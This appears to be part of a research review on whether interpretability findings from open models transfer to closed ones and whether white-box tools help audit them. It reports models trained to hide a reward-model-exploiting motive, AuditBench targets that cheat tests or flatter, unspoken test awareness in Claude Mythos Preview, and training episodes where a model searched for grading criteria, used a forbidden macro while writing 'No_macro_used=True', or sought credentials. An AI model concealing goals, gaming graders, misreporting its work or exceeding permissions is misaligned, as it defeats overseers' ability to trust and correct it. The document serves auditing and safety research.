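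In another experiment, the team replaced the models' standing instructions and measured how the log-odds changed on 400 ANLI questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both made by OpenAI, agreed closely on their predictions (r² = .840), but the new instructions changed those predictions in largely unrelated ways (r² = .095).

### Attention is a poor guide

The five open models gave similar attention to each part of the prompt, with a median agreement of .904. But one model's attention explained about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, so looking only at attention could overstate how similarly the models read the prompts.

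Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer either way. When the team looked only at the size of each effect, attention explained about 20%. Some of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect in every model.

The team also measured how far each deletion moved the final vector, and the models' agreement on this was .843. Most of that agreement arises because deleting a standing instruction moves the vector a long way in any model. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement was .599. Agreement on alignment with v was only .201 over the whole prompt.

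Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access-validity inversion", because signals that require access to internals are stable across models but predict attributions poorly. The term fits attention but is too broad for internal signals in general. For passage sentences, the distance one model's vector moved explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. A surrogate's internals can therefore help identify which sentences matter to another model, though they predict the direction of the effect much less reliably.

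### The noise floor, the ceiling and the reversal

The two models' attributions would agree somewhat even if neither model responded to the content of the sentences. To estimate how much, the team shuffled one model's attributions among parts of prompts that had the same role and position, and for which the models had given the same answers. An r² of .175 remained, mainly because deleting the question makes most models less likely to give their original answer. For passage sentences alone, agreement was .404 before shuffling and .017 after, so .404 is the cleaner measure of agreement about content.

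Hosted models can also give slightly different results when someone repeats a test. The team ran every model five more times and calculated that this noise would still allow an r² of at least .913 for any pair. The observed r² of .451 is far below that limit, though well above the floor. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but they differed from those the team had collected about two months earlier, an example of the versioning problem that Michaelov and colleagues describe.

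The difference between .718 for predictions and .451 for attributions suggests that models agree on answers more than on reasons. But the comparison changes when the team separates questions by their correct answer:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", and both models are right | .214 | .559 |
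| "False", and both models are right | .197 | .508 |

Two competent models usually have positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". A plot of one model's log-odds against the other's has two distant clusters, which produce a high r² even if the values within each cluster are almost unrelated. Most of the .718 therefore reflects agreement on the answer rather than on the level of confidence.

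The last two rows aren't proof of the opposite, because including only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation. The attribution figures are more trustworthy because they stay between about .43 and .56 throughout. Based on them, a surrogate usually seems to give a partly correct account of what another model relied on.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

A partly correct account is more useful if the researcher knows when to trust it. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a sign that an account might be unreliable, using Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. For each question, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on the sentence in the passage that most supported it.

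In the third of questions where this support was strongest, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. On the strong-support questions, a random choice would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched it 63% of the time. Qwen's sentence was therefore a moderately better predictor than word-matching.

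This screen needs no data from the closed model. It also worked for the other five hosted models, which Qwen matched on 76–86% of strong-support questions and 43–53% of the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer could not replace the screen, because the rate of matching sentences was slightly lower for the third of answers in which Qwen was most confident.

The method works best when one sentence states the answer. Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the strong-support questions. The screen was much weaker for questions Qwen answered "false". A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, so there is no sentence to delete.

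The results are worse for auditors, who care most about mistakes, because a surrogate is a poor guide to failures it doesn't share. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, their top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even with strong support. They matched 66–80% of the time when Qwen made the same mistake.

### What the Meta study leaves open

All four benchmarks have a short list of possible answers. Chat replies, computer programs and long plans have no single pair of tokens to compare, so the method would need a different score for them.

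Deleting text also tests which evidence a model uses, not how its circuits process that evidence. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it differently. They could also share a circuit, such as one for matching names, but weight its result differently. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a circuit found in Llama exists in GPT.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the team had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because their interfaces don't provide token probabilities. Repeated sampling could not replace those probabilities, because log-odds can be too large to estimate that way. At log-odds of 30, which GPT-4.1 can exceed, one answer is about ten trillion times as likely as the other, so the less likely one would in practice never appear.

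### Do models converge on the same representations?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives a theoretical reason to expect findings to transfer from open models to closed ones. Under this hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. Researchers usually test this by checking whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.

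*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a flaw in much of the evidence. Common similarity scores rise when vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of examples, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models higher scores. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so both effects make them look more alike.

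Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the examples and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity between language and image models correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in similarity with model size. A measure of whether two models agree on each example's nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

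Others dispute this, arguing for either more similarity between models or less. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that a different kind of overall structure survives the correction and generally becomes more similar as models improve. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 captioned images, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, the same item may be a near neighbour in both models because the collection contains nothing closer.

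This dispute is mainly about comparing images with text, which is harder than comparing two language models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same type stayed stable as the collection grew. Their criticism therefore only slightly weakens the case for using Llama as a surrogate for GPT, though similar representations don't prove that two models use them in the same way.

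Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 open language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should transfer, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

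The evidence gives little support for trusting findings from early layers more than those from late ones. The same paper gives a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. It also finds that untrained models with random weights are more alike than trained ones, so a high score need not mean that two models have learned the same thing. Chlenski and colleagues' layer-by-layer results show the opposite trend. Agreement on attributions was below .08 in roughly the first half of the layers and rose to about .40 at the end. Their measure depends on the answer, which barely exists in the early layers, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

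### Shared features and private ones

Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed comparison because they divide activations into features that people can often name. But training one for each model and matching the two lists of features works badly, partly because the lists are unstable. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that separately trained autoencoders learn mostly different features even if only the random starting point, or seed, differs. A feature may therefore be missing from the second list because of how the autoencoder was trained, rather than because the language models differ.

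Ognev and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training a single list of features for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own translation into and out of the list. The shared list captured 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders, and descriptions of its features could serve several models. Training rewarded reconstructing one model's activations from another's features, so some of the agreement between models comes from the training method. However, the features matched well even when the researchers used each model on its own.

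A shared list can also fit a model that wasn't used to make it. Ognev and colleagues froze their list and trained only a translation for each new model, which worked almost as well as a separate autoencoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result. Its list was made from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 activations and left 13–15% of their variation unexplained, compared with 10.6% for OLMo, the new model. The OLMo figure excludes any loss from translating its activations into the shared format, so the true fit is probably worse.

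A shared list of features emphasises what models have in common. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for differences by reserving part of the list for features that only one model could use. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. In a second comparison, they found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with these features changed the models' behaviour as expected.

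The method has to fill the places it reserves for features exclusive to one model, so some of these "exclusive" features will be false alarms. The examples are still a serious warning for anyone using a surrogate. Censorship and copyright refusals reflect developers' choices about data and training, which are often what an auditor wants to know about. Llama could be a good surrogate for Qwen on grammar or geography and still reveal nothing about how Qwen handles Chinese politics.

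Some behavioural directions did transfer between the same two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, translated it through the shared features and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The best evidence that findings transfer comes from a larger version of this experiment. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 11 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It tested, among other things, the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests.

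The numbers in one model's refusal direction mean nothing in another, which may even have vectors of a different length. The team therefore ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map,

y ≈ xA + b

where x is the first model's activation vector, y is the second's, and A and b are the fitted values. They sent the first model's direction through the map, added the result to the second model and compared its effect with that of the second model's own direction:

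recovery = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_own − E_0)

E is the share of harmless requests that the second model refuses, and E_0 is that share without steering. If the second model's own direction raises refusals from 0% to 80%, and the direction carried over from the first model raises them from 0% to 40%, recovery is 50%.

With a map fitted only on ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the transferred direction worked slightly better than the model's own. Random directions recovered 1% or less. Model size made little difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama achieved 101% recovery on the 70-billion-parameter version.

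The prompts used for the map matter because a linear map is reliable only for the kinds of variation it has seen. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score c between 0 and 1. If the two models really do correspond linearly, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1, the average coverage from ordinary questions (0.88) allows an error of up to 28 degrees. With harmful and harmless prompts included, coverage is 0.995 and the limit is about 6 degrees. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered just 2% of the refusal effect.

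This may explain some earlier failures. Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed (2026), who transferred a "misalignment" direction between model families and found that it changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. Poor coverage is one possible cause, but misalignment might also be harder to transfer than refusal.

These results look much better than the Meta team's, mainly because the task is broader. Almost any model with safety training has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a single direction can capture much of that difference. Sentence attributions depend on how the evidence in a particular passage affects a model's answer. It is therefore much safer to transfer a claim such as "models of this kind have a refusal direction" to closed models than one such as "the model gave this answer because of the second sentence".

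Fitting the map requires the second model's activations, which outside researchers can't get from a closed model. Anyone who has those activations can also find the second model's refusal direction directly. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the same 32 prompts and got 97% recovery. Transferring the direction therefore saves no work for refusal, but its success is strong evidence that these open models have corresponding mechanisms. It remains an assumption that closed models have them too.

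### Training seeds, size and reasoning

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares models trained from different seeds and finds that their internal mechanisms develop in strikingly consistent ways. Different models also pass through similar stages, with some differences in timing. These results give some reassurance that a finding will hold for a second training run of the same model, though it might not. The instability of sparse autoencoders across seeds doesn't contradict them, because those seeds change the analysis tool while the language model stays the same.

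The evidence on size is limited, because the largest models in Armstrong and colleagues' study and in Usama and Chang's have 72 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Refusal transfers well between small and large models, but it occurs in both. A small surrogate cannot help explain a behaviour that appears only in large models, as evaluation awareness may. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a better choice for studying such behaviours, though none of these studies tested a surrogate of that size.

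Reasoning training may create a bigger gap. Leading models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but Chlenski and colleagues measured the first token of the reply, before any reasoning. In a reasoning model, the answer may depend more on a sentence the model wrote itself than on one in the prompt. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with each other, so their results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

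Results for ordinary chat training are encouraging. Armstrong and colleagues transferred directions between models with and without chat training, and recovered 93–101% of the effect on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 61–92% on ARC, a set of science questions. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro would allow a similar test of reinforcement learning, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning.

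A developer could also run this test on a closed model without revealing much. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their general map on 5,400 questions, using one vector from one layer for each. For a closed model as wide as Kimi K3, that would be

5,400 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 77 MB,

less than 2% of the 5 GB daily download limit in Bau's example. The developer could even keep the vectors, fit the map itself and publish only the recovery figure. Outsiders would then know whether a particular direction found in an open model also works in the closed one, although they would have to trust the developer to run the test properly.

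## Whether tools built on open models help audit closed ones

Auditors with white-box access to a closed model would probably use tools developed on open-weight ones. They could examine the model directly instead of assuming that it works like Llama, but they would still need to know whether the tools help them find anything that prompting would not. Researchers test this by hiding a behaviour in a model and checking which tools help people find it.

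### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call the trained model a model organism. If investigators who can read activations succeed more often than those who can only send prompts, access to the activations probably helped.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained to have a hidden motive. The motive was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known errors. The training text included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study,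 which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, from chocolate in recipes to not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the motive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) mentions sparse autoencoders among the techniques that led investigators to it.

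This is weaker evidence for white-box audits than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier success with this model depended on access to its training data. Automated investigators later succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same texts as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data, which an outside auditor might not get.

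Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a human team can play only once because its members then know the answer. Later studies used automated investigators so they could repeat each test many times.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by also penalising confessions.

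The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format, so the target just continues the text it is given. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model writes a varied set of prompts and the investigator receives all the results at once.

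| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and an unscaffolded black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty, a white-box tool, did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reported that this method matched or beat the best existing ones on auditing tests, and its experiments included a closed Claude Haiku model.

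How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the target had learned its secret. For models that had learned from documents and then been trained to imitate evasive answers, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. For those that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without one. When training had penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

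One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling and text completion each led to 15 successes without access to internals. Another model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. No white-box tool exposed this, but user sampling did, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

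A more skilled investigator might have learned more from the models' internals. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

The results still suggest that auditors of a closed model should ask early for permission to write the start of the model's answer and to remove the chat format. Ordinary chat products don't offer these functions, but they reveal much less about a model than its activations do.

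### Pando and the value of a truthful explanation

Black-box tools have an advantage if the model reveals its secret in some format. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training some models to explain themselves truthfully, some to explain themselves falsely and some to give no explanation.

The experiment used 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and the hidden rule behind the decisions used between one and four of them. Some models gave false explanations, citing fields that played no part in the rule. An investigator saw ten cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its decisions on the other 90.

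The paper gives a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of all the information,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the information the tool's output adds about the decision, beyond everything else the investigator has. If the explanation fully reveals the rule, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the predictions, however well it works.

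The measured accuracies, in per cent, follow this pattern:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, was the best source of information when the model gave no explanation or a false one. It beat the examples alone by about 4 to 5 points, and by about 10 when the investigator had only three examples. When the model's explanation was true, it was more useful than relevance patching.

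Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Gradient scores were high for fields that affected the decision. Logit lens scores mostly reflected which field the model was processing, whether or not that field mattered to the rule.

Pando's tasks are artificial, and the investigator couldn't choose which cases to see. But its results suggest that auditors should ask for gradients, which helped most in this test. A company could share every residual-stream vector and still withhold gradients.

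### How researchers train the test models

Conclusions from auditing games also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that showed a planted behaviour equally strongly but had learned it through different training methods. The success of activation oracles varied substantially between these methods.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) offers a partial explanation. It argues that training can damage a model in ways that researchers miss if they check only whether it learned the target behaviour. A damaged model may be easier or harder to audit than a realistic one.

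Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 of the Pando models that had no explanation training. Their general chat scores were 86% of the original Gemma's, and an AI judge could often tell their written reasoning from Gemma's. Some had become so prone to answering "yes" or "no" that they produced no explanation when asked for one. That makes prompting look less useful than it would be on a normal model.

The team retrained these models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the lens's results changed. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged.

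The team also built medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B and planted one of three biases in each. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor examined 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

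Models that kept more of their original abilities were sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder. A tool that translates activations into words showed relevant words more often in models with the racial bias when they had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less often in models with the gender bias when they had kept more of their chat ability (correlation −0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that damage to a model's abilities changes the audit results. A developer testing auditors' tools on a closed model should plant the same behaviour in several ways, because relying on one method could make a tool look much better or worse than it is.

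### Unspoken test awareness in Claude

Developers can apply white-box tools to their own closed models without planting anything in them. One of the most detailed public examples is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how often the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition of this kind is central to Apollo Research's case for giving auditors access to activations.

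The data came from automated behavioural audits, in which another model places Claude in invented situations. Staff removed transcripts where the scenario openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to turn one activation vector into a short description, on the activation just before each of Claude's replies. Claude often stores information there about what it will write. An automated grader looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

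*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the full breakdown by turn, meaning one reply within a conversation:

| Signs of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations showed a clear sign of awareness in 6.8% of turns, while the text showed one in 1.1%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the suspected cases.

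But the verbalizer also missed most of the cases where Claude openly mentioned a test. These made up 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of them. One likely reason is that it read the activations before the reply, while Claude may have recognised the test partway through replying. Auditors would need both the text and the activations.

As a control, staff examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' ordinary coding work. The verbalizer detected awareness of being tested in seven of them, about 0.3%, and the text never mentioned a test. This suggests few false alarms, but the coding work was less dramatic than the audits, and high-stakes conversations with real users might produce more false alarms.

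The team also trained a probe to distinguish prompts that described the situation as a test from prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the 6.5% figure depends on the verbalizer alone. Steering gave better evidence that test awareness affects behavior. When staff suppressed directions related to test awareness in an earlier version of the model, the model misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The effect on deception and power-seeking was small.

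White-box tools also exposed problems during training. Anthropic regularly computed sparse autoencoder features on samples of training transcripts and reviewed the transcripts where feature values were unusually high. A feature for "strategic manipulation" led staff to an episode where the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. In another case, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, although Claude's text did not. Staff did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

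### Rebuilding one tool for Gemma and Claude

The natural language autoencoder is the clearest example of a technique used on both open and closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built versions for the closed models Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and published training code and finished versions for open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The tool has two parts. An activation verbalizer turns a vector h into a text description z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

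‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. A description that omits important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours descriptions that preserve what the vector contains. No human has to label the vectors.

The procedure for building the tool carries over from Gemma to Claude, but a tool trained for Gemma can't be used on Claude. Its two parts, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation being studied. For each new model, researchers have to collect activations, then train the tool first on text summaries and then with reinforcement learning. They also have to choose a layer and adjust the scale of the vectors they feed to the verbalizer. A finished tool appears to work on closely related versions of the same model, so an auditor might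 not have to repeat this work for every checkpoint.

The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s:

36 hours × 16 = 576 GPU-hours

That is about a fifth of the 3,000 GPU-hours in NAIRR's worked example, so a university group could obtain enough computing time. A much larger closed model would need more, and the trainable copies would have to stay on machines the developer trusted. The tool is also slow to use. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

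The team tested the tool on the Claude model with a hidden motive from the 2025 game. An automated investigator with the tool could identify the motive without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. A sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text did not reliably help. The tool's success depended heavily on which layer it read. A version that read activations just before the middle of the model described reward-model bias, while one that read them two-thirds of the way through described individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

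The descriptions also contain many false details. One named a historical source that the text never mentioned, although the text was about the source's period of Korean history. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, as are claims that recur over several tokens. A tool with lower reconstruction error is not necessarily better than one built for a different model. The Opus 4.6 version reconstructed activations less accurately than the two Haiku versions but did best on four of five tests with known answers.

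### Causes that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour can leave traces throughout a model's activations, so the tool may show a concept unrelated to the prompt. For example, a mention of reward models during a conversation about omelettes would give an investigator an obvious lead.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tools also explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, input names misled Gemma 3 27B about a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

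The team collected many such cases by changing prompts and measuring the effects. They then gave other models the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some of these models could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for Gemma and Qwen3 8B, and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For changes that did affect behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

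These results deserve weight because the team includes people who helped develop the tools. The team also revisited four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had explained odd behaviour, mostly in Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour, without the tool.

The test excluded activation patching and steering, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. Those methods might still reveal causes that reading activations does not. Anyone could also check the answers to the test's questions by changing the prompt, whereas a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested is harder to check. But Karvonen and colleagues reasonably treat failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

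### Preparing a tool for a closed model

An auditor can write the code for a tool and practise on open models such as Llama or Gemma using public computing infrastructure. The access the auditor then needs to a closed model depends on the tool. Probes and sparse autoencoders need activations, relevance patching needs gradients, and a natural language autoencoder needs trainable copies of the model. The developer could train these copies itself or let the auditor train them inside a secure environment.

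The auditor then has to calibrate the tool on the closed model, because a score from Gemma is a poor guide to what is normal for Claude. In a study of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as test-aware if any of 50 sampled tokens showed signs of awareness. By that measure, 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) were positive, so a rate of 5% in an audit would be barely above the background. Auditors would need a sample of the model's ordinary conversations to measure that background, and usually only the developer has one.

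Steering also needs calibration. Anthropic studied an episode where Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model try ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task. An auditor who expected strengthening the feature to increase unsafe behaviour would have misread the result.

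Finally, the tool needs to be tested on the closed model itself, in cases where the right answer is known. A developer could use several training methods to plant behaviours in some copies of the model, and leave other copies unchanged to count false alarms. The auditor would examine all the copies without knowing which had been changed, first with prompts alone and then with the tool.

Developers could also use naturally occurring faults whose causes they have already confirmed. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Natural language autoencoders showed that the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian long before it replied, and staff then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A developer could give auditors that version of the model and the Russian replies, withhold the explanation, and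 see whether access to activations helped them find it.
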